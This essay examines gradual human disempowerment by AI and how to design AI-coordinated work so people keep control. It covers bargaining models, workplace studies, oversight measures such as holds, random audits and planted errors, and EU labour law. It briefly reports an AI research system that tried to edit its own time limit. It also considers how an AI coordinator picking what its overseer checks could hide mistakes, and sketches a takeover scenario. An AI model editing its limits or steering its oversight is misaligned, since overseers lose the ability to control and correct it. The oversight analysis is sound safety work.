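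Kulveit replied that this makes people depend more on the state, because shares and tax revenue only help them if a government enforces their claims. Davidson pointed out that property already depends completely on the state. That's true, but wages give people something to fall back on. One of Kulveit's co-authors illustrated this by comparing a worker, who can lose their savings without starving, with a pensioner, who might starve without their pension.

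Most people also own little capital. Davidson agrees that influence could therefore end up with a small number of people, but he doubts that everyone would lose it. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI, meaning roughly AI that does what people want, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose influence. It offers much less reassurance to someone who lives on wages, because that person would have no say under either outcome.

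Kulveit also doubts that the people at the top would stay in charge. He gives the example of the British King, who has almost no say in how much tax is collected in his name or what happens to it. A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which is more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it gives little reason to think that the change would go unnoticed.

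Davidson adds that losing influence might be good, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and a well-aligned AI that made decisions for them could give them more of what they want. Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president, the country is moving toward a personal dictatorship. Either arrangement could still turn out well, but we can't tell from the word "aligned" which one a country would get.

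### Premise 4: the losses will reinforce one another

Governments restrain companies, and public opinion restrains governments, so people's loss of influence over one might not spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues think it would, because these systems can influence each other for harm as easily as for good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape policy and culture.

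Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but people then depend for money on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, when in reality people notice what is happening and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

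Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted surveillance and policing to weaken resistance. They also think that a country that limits AI to protect its citizens could fall behind one that doesn't. Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with co-author David Duvenaud applies this point about competition to democracy. If millions of unemployed people become full-time activists, governments that restrict civil liberties might gain an advantage over those that respect them.

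The historical examples are inconclusive. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI, but they could withhold scripts that the studios still needed. Their case supports Jedlička on resistance and Kulveit and colleagues on where people's power comes from.

Davidson asked why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't reinforce one another in doing so. If people keep their money, for example, they can pay for the culture they prefer. Kulveit replied that culture also shapes what people prefer, and that people can influence culture without money. People in India and Pakistan with very little money run anonymous accounts that influence political debate among far richer Americans.

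Reinforcement can also be real without being disastrous. Suppose AI costs people 2 points of influence in each of the three systems, and each point lost in one system costs k points in each of the other two. The effects spread back and forth, and the total loss in each system is:

2 + 2(2k) + 2(2k)² + … = 2 / (1 − 2k)

| Knock-on effect (k) | Total loss in each system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 |
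| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 or more | Keeps growing until no influence is left |

If k were 0.4 and resistance cancelled half of each knock-on effect, the loss would fall from 10 points to 3.3. The premise is plausible about the direction of these effects, but the argument also depends on their size, and nobody has measured anything like k.

### Premise 5: the result may be irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose both their influence and the means of recovering it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI alone doesn't meet this demanding standard, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

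Davidson thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People would understand it far better once it had begun, and they could use AI to help solve it. He also doubts that cooperation would be very hard, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders would have strong personal reasons to stay in control.

One of the paper's authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover of whatever they controlled. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct.

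The early stages may also look like success. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the first companies to adopt AI do well, and their competitors follow. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. The board could still change course, but doing so would cost more each year.

Mohseni uses an idea from research on war that makes waiting look riskier. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because nothing will hold it to them later. The weaker side may therefore do best to act early, while it still has some power, although that is also when it has the least evidence that it needs to act.

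Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defends the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but says he knows of no good solution. Irreversibility is still the premise with the least evidence. People have lost and regained control of institutions before, but those institutions all needed people to run them, so we can't tell from history whether people could regain control of one that didn't.

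### What changes when AI still needs people

Kulveit and colleagues treat labour and thought together, but role inversion separates them, because an AI system has taken over the planning while people still do some of the work. This should protect people to some extent, since a café can't serve coffee without its baristas.

Much of the protection that "Gradual Disempowerment" describes depends on people understanding what they are taking part in. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh rule gently, because they can see what their actions would do. Someone who has only a fragment of a job can refuse it, but often can't tell which fragments to refuse. An institution could therefore escape this check while it still needed people's labor.

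It could also need workers in general without needing any particular worker, which greatly reduces what each one can ask for.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a task is worth 1 and needs one coordinator and any one of m equally capable workers. How should the coordinator and the workers divide that value?

One answer is the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that everyone enters a room one at a time, in random order. The person whose arrival first makes the task possible gets the whole 1. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they get across all the possible orders. With two workers, Ann and Ben, there are six:

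| Order of arrival | Who makes the task possible |
|---|---|
| Coordinator, Ann, Ben | Ann |
| Coordinator, Ben, Ann | Ben |
| Ann, coordinator, Ben | Coordinator |
| Ann, Ben, coordinator | Coordinator |
| Ben, coordinator, Ann | Coordinator |
| Ben, Ann, coordinator | Coordinator |

The coordinator gets 4/6 and each worker gets 1/6. In general, the coordinator makes the task possible unless it arrives first, which happens in one order out of every m + 1. A worker does so only by arriving second, straight after the coordinator. So:

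coordinator's share = 1 − 1/(m + 1) = m/(m + 1)

each worker's share = 1/(m + 1) × 1/m = 1/(m(m + 1))

With nine workers, the coordinator gets 0.9 and each worker gets 1/90, or about 0.011. The workers get only 0.1 between them, even though the task can't be done without at least one of them.

If the nine workers agree to bargain as one, there are only two parties. Each party arrives second in half of the possible orders, so each gets 0.5. Split equally, the workers' share is about 0.056 each, five times what each got separately.

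Competition among coordinators also helps workers. Suppose k coordinators could each run the task. The m workers collectively receive the full value of 1 whenever a coordinator arrives first, so their combined share is k/(m + k). With three coordinators and nine workers, that share is 3/12, or 0.25.

A robot has the opposite effect. If the coordinator has a robot that can do the task for free, no worker ever adds anything, so the workers get nothing. If using the robot costs 0.2, the coordinator can make 0.8 without the workers, which leaves only 0.2 to bargain over.

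| Situation, with nine workers | Coordinators' total | Workers' total | Each worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinator, workers separate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Three competing coordinators, workers separate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.028 |
| Nine competing coordinators, workers separate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| One coordinator, workers bargain as one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| Three competing coordinators, workers bargain as one | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
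| One coordinator with a robot that costs 0.2, workers separate | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| One coordinator with a robot that costs 0.2, workers bargain as one | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| One coordinator with a free robot | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a robot that costs 0.2, workers who bargain as a group get exactly what they would have got by bargaining separately without the robot. The robot has this effect even if it does no work, as long as the coordinator could use it.

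### What the example means for role inversion

These shares aren't a forecast of wages. Open competition could push wages lower, since a worker who asked for 0.011 might lose the job to one who asked for 0.010. But workers won't accept less than they can earn elsewhere, and a minimum wage can stop the undercutting. The example shows how far people's bargaining power can fall while they are still essential as a group.

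Decomposition can cause such a fall by itself. Few people can handle every step of letting a flat, but almost anyone with a phone can photograph its rooms. A coordinator that splits a job into simple fragments raises m for each one. If m rises from 1 to 9, the coordinator's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though no AI has replaced a worker.

An AI coordinator can also make it harder for workers to bargain together, since they may not know who the others are. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) similarly reports that when AI took over part of the coordinating, employees had fewer reasons and chances to talk to one another about the work. They came to follow the AI by default, and it became harder for them to deviate from it.

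Competition among coordinators is easy to overestimate. A thousand copies of one AI system count as a single coordinator if one company sets the terms for all of them. Separate companies that rent the same model might still compete for workers, but a single marketplace that handled all their hiring could set the terms instead.

The coordinator's share also doesn't go to the AI. At Andon Market, it would go to Andon Labs if the shop made any money. The example supports Davidson here, because the workers lose to a human or corporate owner. Kulveit would reply that an owner who never looks at the plan may receive the money without deciding much.

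Mohseni reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose the AI could produce 100 with all the resources and people's help, but only 60 with all the resources and no help. If it cares nothing for people, it will give up at most 40% of the resources to get their help. Suppose also that people need 20% to keep working, and 30% to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal that benefits both sides is then possible. More generally, one is possible when:

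θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Here θ is the share of its full output that the AI can produce alone (0.6), x̄ is the share of resources that keeps people working (0.2), and x_h is the share that leaves them as well off as before (0.3). The condition holds because 0.6 is less than 0.7. It would fail if the AI could produce 75 alone.

People may not get such a deal even when one is possible. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and by then people might have lost land or energy to AI, leaving them worse off than before AI existed. In Mohseni's illustration, AI gradually becomes more independent and better at bargaining. The bargaining pushes people below their old standard of living while the AI still needs them enough for a good deal to be possible.

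Mohseni concludes that people who can no longer withhold anything important or impose serious penalties will have to rely on AI that cares about them. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, is more optimistic, arguing that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. That may be right about deliberate harm, but it doesn't help people who need the same land and energy as the AI.

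### What the workplace studies add

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep close human control to lose out to those that hand control to AI. Research on self-managing groups offers rare evidence of how strictly competition determines the way companies organise work, and it suggests the pressure is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. In Durham, a fragmented unit kept operating alongside a self-managing team that performed considerably better with the same cutting technology.

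A company that gives people only fragments of an AI system's plan is therefore choosing to do so, and that choice may be causing delays and absences without the company realizing it. Giving workers more autonomy doesn't always raise output, but it has done so often enough that a company can't assume it would lose money by trying it.

The same evidence suggests that good results may not protect people's autonomy. Volvo closed its Kalmar plant even though it was efficient, and managers at the Standard Motor Company turned against self-organising work gangs that were doing well.

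These workers lost their autonomy while their employers still needed labour. British miners lost part of their power when the MINOS system showed managers what was happening at the coal face, though the mines still needed them. This and the bargaining example suggest that the first premise is incomplete. An institution's need for people gives them influence only if they can withhold something it can't easily get elsewhere.

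The closures also complicate Jedlička's point about resistance. There was plenty of resistance, but much of it came from managers, and from workers who were not in the groups and voted against extending or keeping them. Conflict can change what happens without favouring the people who stand to lose influence.

A few mines and factories provide some evidence about how organisations treat people whose work they still need, which is the situation in role inversion. They can't show what will happen to states or cultures.

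### If AI deals with the unexpected better

The practical case for autonomous groups assumed that the people doing a job handle surprises best. In the earlier break-even example, a group spent an hour a week on meetings and training but fixed faults in 5 minutes instead of 20, so it needed more than four faults a week to save time overall.

Suppose an AI coordinator can diagnose a fault and talk any worker through the repair in 7 minutes. The group then saves only 2 minutes per fault, so it needs more than 30 faults a week to come out ahead. If the AI cuts the time to 5 minutes, the group can never make up the lost hour. Autonomy would lose its advantage in mines and other unpredictable places, and fragmented work would make more economic sense.

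However, choosing a repair depends on someone first noticing the problem. In the flat example, only the photographer could smell the damp. People would keep this advantage until sensors or robots could notice as much.

Whether AI is "better" also depends on the measure. An AI coordinator that reschedules home visits faster than any manager could may still be maximising punctuality in ways that leave clients worse off. Someone who understands the whole job can object that the plan no longer serves its purpose. That ability can be valuable even when the AI outperforms people on everything the company measures, but it won't appear in the output figures, so a company that competes on those figures has little reason to pay for it.

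An hour out of a 40-hour week is only 2.5% of working time, and an employer might get some of it back through lower absence and easier recruitment. But employers no longer need to attract workers when workers are easy to find, as at Uddevalla. Capable robots would remove that need for employers in general. Autonomy would then survive mainly where workers, owners or lawmakers wanted it for its own sake and had the power to insist on it.

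## Designing work so that people keep judgement and control

An AI coordinator may not explain its plan or wait for objections unless someone designs it to. An owner who wants people to keep some judgement and control can use six main measures.

| Measure | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Give people whole tasks | Nobody connects the smell of damp with the stain on the ceiling |
| Let a group divide its own share of the work | One person's shortcut becomes another person's delay |
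| Tell people the purpose and who or what is asking | A photographer unknowingly helps the owner keep a tenant's deposit |
| Let a refusal or question change the plan | A rejection only sends the item back for another attempt |
| Keep goals and measures for people, with scheduled reviews | Punctual visits replace the aim of keeping clients safe and well |
| Keep people practised | The person who should take over no longer knows how |

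### Whole tasks, and groups that divide them

A task is whole when the person doing it can see whether the result is good. At the flat, one person could inspect the rooms, check the repairs and show applicants round. That person would smell the damp, notice that the repair list left it out, and expect applicants to ask about it.

A coordinator still has reasons to split the job, since small tasks are easy to describe and many people can do them. Its builder could counter this by adding a penalty to its calculations for each handover, where one person has to rely on what another saw or did. If giving the inspection and the viewings to different people saves £15 in fees but the handover adds a £25 penalty, the coordinator will give both to the same person.

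Masters and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which an AI manager can break at a penalty. The penalty for handovers is a soft constraint, so the coordinator could still split a job when splitting saved a lot. People who can do several tasks are harder to find and can ask for more money, which is a drawback for the owner but an advantage for the workers.

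When a whole task is too big for one person, the coordinator could give a group a result to produce and a deadline, and let the group split and assign the work. The coordinator would then have to stop monitoring the work and receive only the finished results, because a live record of who did what would weaken the group, as MINOS weakened the British miners.

The trials of self-managing groups provide fairly good evidence that this measure improves job satisfaction and reduces absence, but output rose only about half the time. Groups also need time to form. The Durham miners chose their teammates and worked together for more than a year, so strangers who accept the same one-day job through a marketplace probably won't get the same benefit.

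### Saying what the work is for

Explaining the purpose may take the least effort of the six, since the coordinator already has the owner's instructions and could add a few lines to each request. For example, it could tell the photographer that the pictures will help decide how much of the deposit the last tenant gets back, that an AI system is arranging the work, and how to reach the owner. The agent that Tang and colleagues built already begins by explaining the goal.

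People may also work more willingly when they know the purpose of a task. Chandler and Kapelner (*Breaking monotony with meaning*, 2013) gave about 2,500 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the same image-labelling task and told only some of them what it was for. Those workers were more likely to take part and produced more, with no significant change in quality. The experiment measured effort and didn't test whether people who know the purpose are better at spotting a bad plan or refusing a harmful one. The argument that they are rests mainly on Barnard's point that people can't properly accept an order without knowing what it is for, and on examples like the photographer's.

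Telling people everything can also do harm by biasing their work. A photographer who sympathises with the tenant might leave out a scratch, and one who wants more work from the owner might photograph it twice. For the same reason, medical researchers often don't tell the person reading a scan whether the patient received the drug. The owner could explain what the photographs are for without saying how much money is in dispute.

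People also need to know whether a request comes from a person or a program, and they can't always tell from behaviour. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that complained after Wikipedia blocked it. Some editors argued that an existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others pointed out that the rule was written for bots that edit fast and in large numbers, but an AI agent can edit at a person's pace, as this one did. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to declare it. RentAHuman's labels were no substitute for such a declaration, since they marked nearly every early posting as human.

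### A refusal that changes the plan

In Masters and colleagues' model, the AI manager can change the plan but workers can't. Workers can complete tasks, use tools and ask for information when a task is unclear, so a worker who thinks the plan is wrong can only send a message.

The simplest change would be to give workers one of the manager's powers, the power to place a hold when they object to a piece of work. A hold would add a new task, "answer this objection", and everything that depends on the disputed work would wait until that task was done. The builder would make this a hard constraint, so that the coordinator couldn't schedule around it, and would name a person who can lift the hold. The coordinator would also have to ignore holds when it rates workers, because otherwise people would soon learn not to use them.

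A hold costs time, and some people will place one by mistake or to get a better fee. It also doesn't help someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, make this point about pause buttons, which are useless unless people can tell what an agent has done and when to stop it. They studied a computational biology laboratory whose staff test how well AI agents do routine research, and they list four conditions for effective oversight:

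- **Knowledge** of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of what it is doing.
- **Control** over its behaviour.
- **Intervention** in time to prevent harm.

Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh divide the responsibility between the companies that build agents, which decide what people can see and change, and the companies that deploy them, which decide whether people have the time and authority to act. This is close to joint optimization, because a well-designed control panel is little help to someone who has a minute per decision.

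### What Wikipedia's editors won

The best field evidence that people can change an automated system that judges their work comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers write the articles and some of them run bots, programs that edit automatically. One bot, ClueBot NG, finds and removes vandalism. In January 2026, Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and three colleagues published a study in MIS Quarterly of the bot's introduction in 2010. They analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the bot was awaiting approval.

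University of Colorado Boulder's summary of the results, *The rise of the bot boss*, reports that ClueBot was catching about 70% of vandalism at the time but also overruling people who had done nothing wrong. After contributors objected, the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time. Thatcher calls this "a bot-human-bot negotiation", in which contributors couldn't change the bot but could go to a committee, which went back to the developers.

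Dalgali and Crowston explain in *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots* that nobody may run a bot on Wikipedia without permission from the Bot Approvals Group, the committee whose members include bot developers, users and editors. They analysed the project pages of 100 bots and found that approval was related to a bot's usefulness, to value-based decision making, and to whether it ran automatically or manually. ClueBot's developers had a strong reason to listen because the group could have refused permission, a power that a café's staff do not have over their AI manager.

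In the discussion on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one person asked what a message about "possible vandalism" meant. A developer replied that the bot had made a mistake, apparently because it didn't recognise web colour codes, and promised a fix. Another contributor hadn't realised from the bot's harsh warning that they could undo its change. They also worried that trying again would make the bot treat them more and more as a vandal.

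This contributor already had the right to challenge the bot but didn't know it. In *Beyond opening up the black box*, Geiger (2017) draws on ethnographic research on Wikipedia to describe how much local expertise people have to learn before they can take part in such an automated place. Newcomers have the least of this expertise, so each decision should include a plain explanation of the right to object.

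The study has limits. Wikipedia's contributors are volunteers who can argue for weeks without risking their wages, and they argue in public. The study covers only what people wrote, so it misses those who gave up silently. The bot's error rate might also have fallen without the objections, since its developers wanted it to work. Still, the debates led to the changes in the bot's authority and the appeals process, so the study is good evidence that objections can change an automated system when a committee has the power to reject it.

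A committee would be too slow for one flat, where a hold has to take effect within a day. But it would suit a letting agency that wanted its staff to have a say in the coordinator's standing rules.

### Goals, measures and scarce attention

A council that wants to keep control of its goals could store them and the measures where the coordinator can read but not edit them. The coordinator could suggest a new measure, but couldn't use it until a person agreed. Each measure would also have an expiry date. After three months, for example, the coordinator would have to stop using "visits completed on time" unless councillors had talked to some clients and renewed it.

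Storing limits where the system can't change them is a sensible precaution. Passi and Singh recall that in 2024 the company Sakana AI tested an AI system that does research and gave its experiments a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

Human oversight mainly takes up people's attention. An employee who approves 400 repairs in a seven-hour shift has about a minute for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the employee can do only 42. Passi and Singh recommend giving people oversight duties only if they also get the time, training and authority to carry them out. They also want builders to add deliberate pauses for inspection at well-chosen points. Both recommendations require planning for reviewers' limited attention. The agency can hire more reviewers, slow the coordinator down,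 or choose which 42 repairs to check.

Letting the coordinator choose all 42 repairs to check would give it control over what its overseer sees. The agency could instead have it choose the 30 it considers riskiest and draw the other 12 at random. Suppose 20 of the day's 400 repairs are mistakes, and 10 of these are among the riskiest 30. The employee would find those 10 and, on average, about 0.3 more among the random 12 (12 × 10/370).

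Over a month of 21 working days, the random checks cover 252 supposedly safe repairs and should find about seven mistakes, even though they look like a waste on any one day. If they found 20, the agency would know that the coordinator had become worse at judging risk, which it would never learn from the items the coordinator selected.

The agency could also use such a record to decide when to check less. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes "justified delegation", under which an AI system gets wider powers only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that people can detect its failures and recover from them, and that human control works. The review offers this as a rule of thumb, and nobody has shown that it prevents accidents, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to give the AI more power.

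### Practice and planted errors

People lose their ability to take over if they never plan a job themselves. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and stop noticing mistakes. That is plausible, but they did their fieldwork with people whose job is to look for an agent's mistakes, so it can't show how quickly ordinary users stop looking.

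An agency could have its staff plan one flat in 20 from start to finish without the coordinator. If each of those flats takes four extra hours, this adds an average of 12 minutes per flat across all the agency's flats. The agency would also find out whether its staff or the coordinator let flats more successfully, a comparison it can't make if the coordinator plans everything.

Planting errors can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. At airports, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Software engineers have long used a similar method, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults their tests miss.

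Suppose the agency plants 20 bad repairs among a month's approvals and the employee catches 14, or 70%. The employee also catches 35 real mistakes that month. If real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, then:

estimated real mistakes = 35 / 0.7 = 50

About 15 of the real mistakes got through. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the total number of real mistakes between about 40 and 76.

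The method also depends on planting errors that are hard to notice. A repair at ten times the normal price is easy to invent but also easy to catch. The failures that Passi and Singh describe would make a better test, because the agents appeared to have finished their tasks and only a closer look revealed a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. A missing task, such as a room that nobody inspected, is even harder to notice.

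The agency should tell staff that it plants errors, and the software has to withdraw any that staff approve by mistake before someone replaces a working boiler. The agency should also be careful about punishing low scores. An employee with one minute per approval may catch few planted errors however hard they try, and their low score would then reflect the workload.

### The flat, redesigned

With all six measures in place, the coordinator might offer the flat's inspection, repairs and viewings as one job to an inspector and a repairer who often work together. Both would be able to see the lease, the inventory and the whole plan, and would know that an AI system is running the plan for the owner. They would visit the flat together and then agree who will do what.

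The owner has written down her priorities: a sound flat first, then a fair deduction from the deposit, then a quick letting. She rereads them when the repair list arrives. The inspector and the repairer can each place a hold, which only she can lift. They also occasionally plan the work on a flat without the coordinator. The coordinator still compares the photographs with the inventory, writes the advertisement, books the viewings and ranks the applicants.

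On the first visit, the repairer smells damp, looks up at the stain and suspects a leaking pipe. The repair would cost more than the £600 limit, so the repairer puts the advertisement on hold. The owner can pay for the repair or accept a lower rent, but she can't let the flat without knowing about the leak.

All the figures in the next table are invented. They assume that workers earn £25 an hour and that an empty flat loses £40 a day in rent. One flat in ten has a hidden fault, which costs the owner £2,000 if nobody finds it before the new tenant moves in.

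| Average per flat | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the new tenant moves in | 17 | 18 |
| Paid hours | 8 | 11 |
| Pay | £200 | £275 |
| Rent lost through the extra day | £0 | £40 |
| Hidden faults found in time | 20% | 80% |
| Loss from faults found too late | £160 | £40 |
| Total of these costs | £360 | £355 |
| Who can stop the process | Owner | Owner, inspector or repairer |

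The extra hours are for the joint visit, practice and reading the plan. The extra day allows for discussion and unnecessary holds. On these figures the redesign saves £5, which isn't enough to pay the owner for the extra half-hour she would probably spend on it.

The result depends heavily on how common hidden faults are. The redesign adds £115 in pay and lost rent, and it finds another 60% of faults in time, so:

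saving = fault rate × 0.6 × £2,000 − £115

It breaks even when about 9.6% of flats have a hidden fault. In an old building where 20% do, it saves £125 per flat. In a new building where 2% do, it costs £91 more per flat than the original.

It also depends on who suffers from a missed fault. If the new tenant has a damp bedroom all winter and the owner loses only £500, the redesign costs the owner £85 more per flat at the original 10% fault rate. The redesign might still be better for everyone taken together, but the owner decides whether to adopt it.

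### Cheaper competitors

An agency that kept the original design could charge less, and applicants would see the lower rent long before they noticed the damp. This objection is much weaker for some of the six measures, because they cost almost nothing. Explaining the purpose takes a few lines of text. Renewing a measure every three months takes a few hours, which an agency can spread over hundreds of flats. A hold costs little unless someone uses it.

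Assigning whole tasks, letting groups manage themselves and having people practise their skills all take paid time, either on every job or at regular intervals, so these measures are much more vulnerable to cost pressure. They can still save more than they cost where faults are common, as in the old building.

An owner under price pressure has good reason to drop even a cheap measure if it mainly benefits tenants or workers. For example, a photographer who knows about the deposit dispute might refuse the job. Keeping such measures in place would require a rule that also binds competitors.

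### Participation as a formality

A company could adopt all six measures without changing anything. Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when people get a pause button, an approval prompt or a progress report without the conditions they need to use it. The trials of self-managing groups described earlier give reason to worry, because management kept control of output targets in all of them.

The agency's records could help distinguish real from nominal participation by showing how many holds people placed, how long the owner took to answer, and how often the plan changed. If 10% of flats have a hidden fault, about 100 in 1,000 lettings should have something to object to. If an agency has no holds in 1,000 lettings, its workers probably can't see the faults or are afraid to mention them. ClueBot's critics would count as real participants, since their objections led to changes in the bot.

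Counting accepted objections can also go wrong. If the agency rewarded its managers for accepting many objections, they would find plenty of trivial ones to accept. Passi and Singh recommend independent review and access to incident records, which would make this harder to hide.

The redesigned process for the flat also leaves out the former tenant, who may lose part of the deposit but can't place a hold, being neither the owner nor one of the workers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that people in this position need their own channels for notice, contestation and remedy. The coordinator could send the tenant the photographs and the proposed deductions, and wait for a reply before anyone moved the money.

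### When the AI judges better

Human control can also make results worse. In the pooled experiments described earlier, when the AI was better than the people, the two working together did worse than the AI alone. If AI coordinators keep improving, a growing share of people's objections will be mistaken.

That is a strong argument against letting people replace the coordinator's decisions with their own, but a much weaker one against letting them pause it. Suppose a needless hold wastes one day, or £40, and a justified one prevents a £2,000 loss. If p is the share of holds that are justified, and someone then finds out who was right, holds are worth having when:

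p × £2,000 > (1 − p) × £40

This is true whenever p is above about 2%, so the right to stop the job would still be worthwhile even if the repairer were wrong 19 times out of 20. An override is different, because someone who is usually wrong will usually make things worse by overriding. The argument for holds fails where stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for an ambulance dispatcher.

This objection doesn't undermine the case for having people set the goals, either. A coordinator may be far better than the council at raising the share of punctual visits, but that doesn't settle whether punctuality is the right goal for the council. The case for telling people the purpose of their work holds for a similar reason. A photographer can object to keeping a tenant's deposit without being better than the AI at planning.

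The case for whole tasks and self-managing groups weakens more, since their advantage in dealing with surprises shrinks as AI systems and sensors improve. Practice becomes more like insurance against the coordinator failing. An agency might reasonably stop paying for practice if its staff could never do better than the coordinator, as long as it was also prepared for the coordinator to stop working after staff had forgotten how to let a flat.

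## Laws and bargaining over AI direction of work

A letting agency that explains its plans and lets workers pause them could lose business to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to do so. The European Union and California now have some rules of this kind. Most apply late in the process, when software has evaluated a worker and someone may lose a job. They have much less effect at the start, when an owner or AI coordinator decides what the work is for and how to divide it.

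### The Platform Work Directive

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives them four main protections:

- If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise.
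- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance.
- Only a human being can decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and give workers a private channel for talking to one another.

Workers can also contest significant decisions and ask a person to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The reviewers need training and the authority to overrule the software, and the platform can't punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must work with workers' representatives to assess how its automated decisions affect people.

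Mistaken suspensions seem to be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of these workers of wrongdoing, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed.

But a rule about dismissals doesn't cover the instructions that come before them. Drivers in Human Rights Watch's wider research said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Nobody had suspended these drivers, so such a rule would not have required a human to make any decision.

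The rule is also a poor fit for one-off tasks, because an AI coordinator that judges a photographer's work to be bad can hire someone else next time. The directive extends the rule to other decisions that do as much harm as a suspension, but a photographer who stops getting offers may never learn that there was a decision to contest.

### Who met the deadline

National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had carried out parts of the directive. Germany and Denmark hadn't published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, adds that unions fear some governments will use the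 occasion to weaken existing labour law.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies, so a courier in Berlin generally can't rely on it against a private platform until Germany passes its own law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a government for being late, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistleblowers, but the people who went without protection get none of that money.

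Older laws help some workers directed by AI systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain fully automated decisions. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike.

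A platform can also use subcontractors, which makes it harder to tell who the employer is. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a proposal from the Bundesrat, the upper house of Germany's parliament, to require food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly.

### The AI Act and a possible wider law

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It treats an AI system as high-risk if an employer uses it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate them, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. An AI coordinator that gives fewer jobs to slower carers clearly falls under this. One that sends whichever carer is free might not, unless it also evaluates the visits. The list doesn't include splitting a job into tasks, although that step determines how much of the job each person can see.

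Under the EU AI Act, employers have fairly light duties even when a system is high-risk. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) summarises them as telling workers before using the system and making sure that people oversee it. Companies that supply the AI have more duties. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. The Act already bans using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

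Neither law deals directly with a bad target. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that a system can comply with data protection rules while imposing unreasonable workloads or unfair schedules. The council's 15-minute visits would be an example, because a lawful system could keep sending carers away from confused clients.

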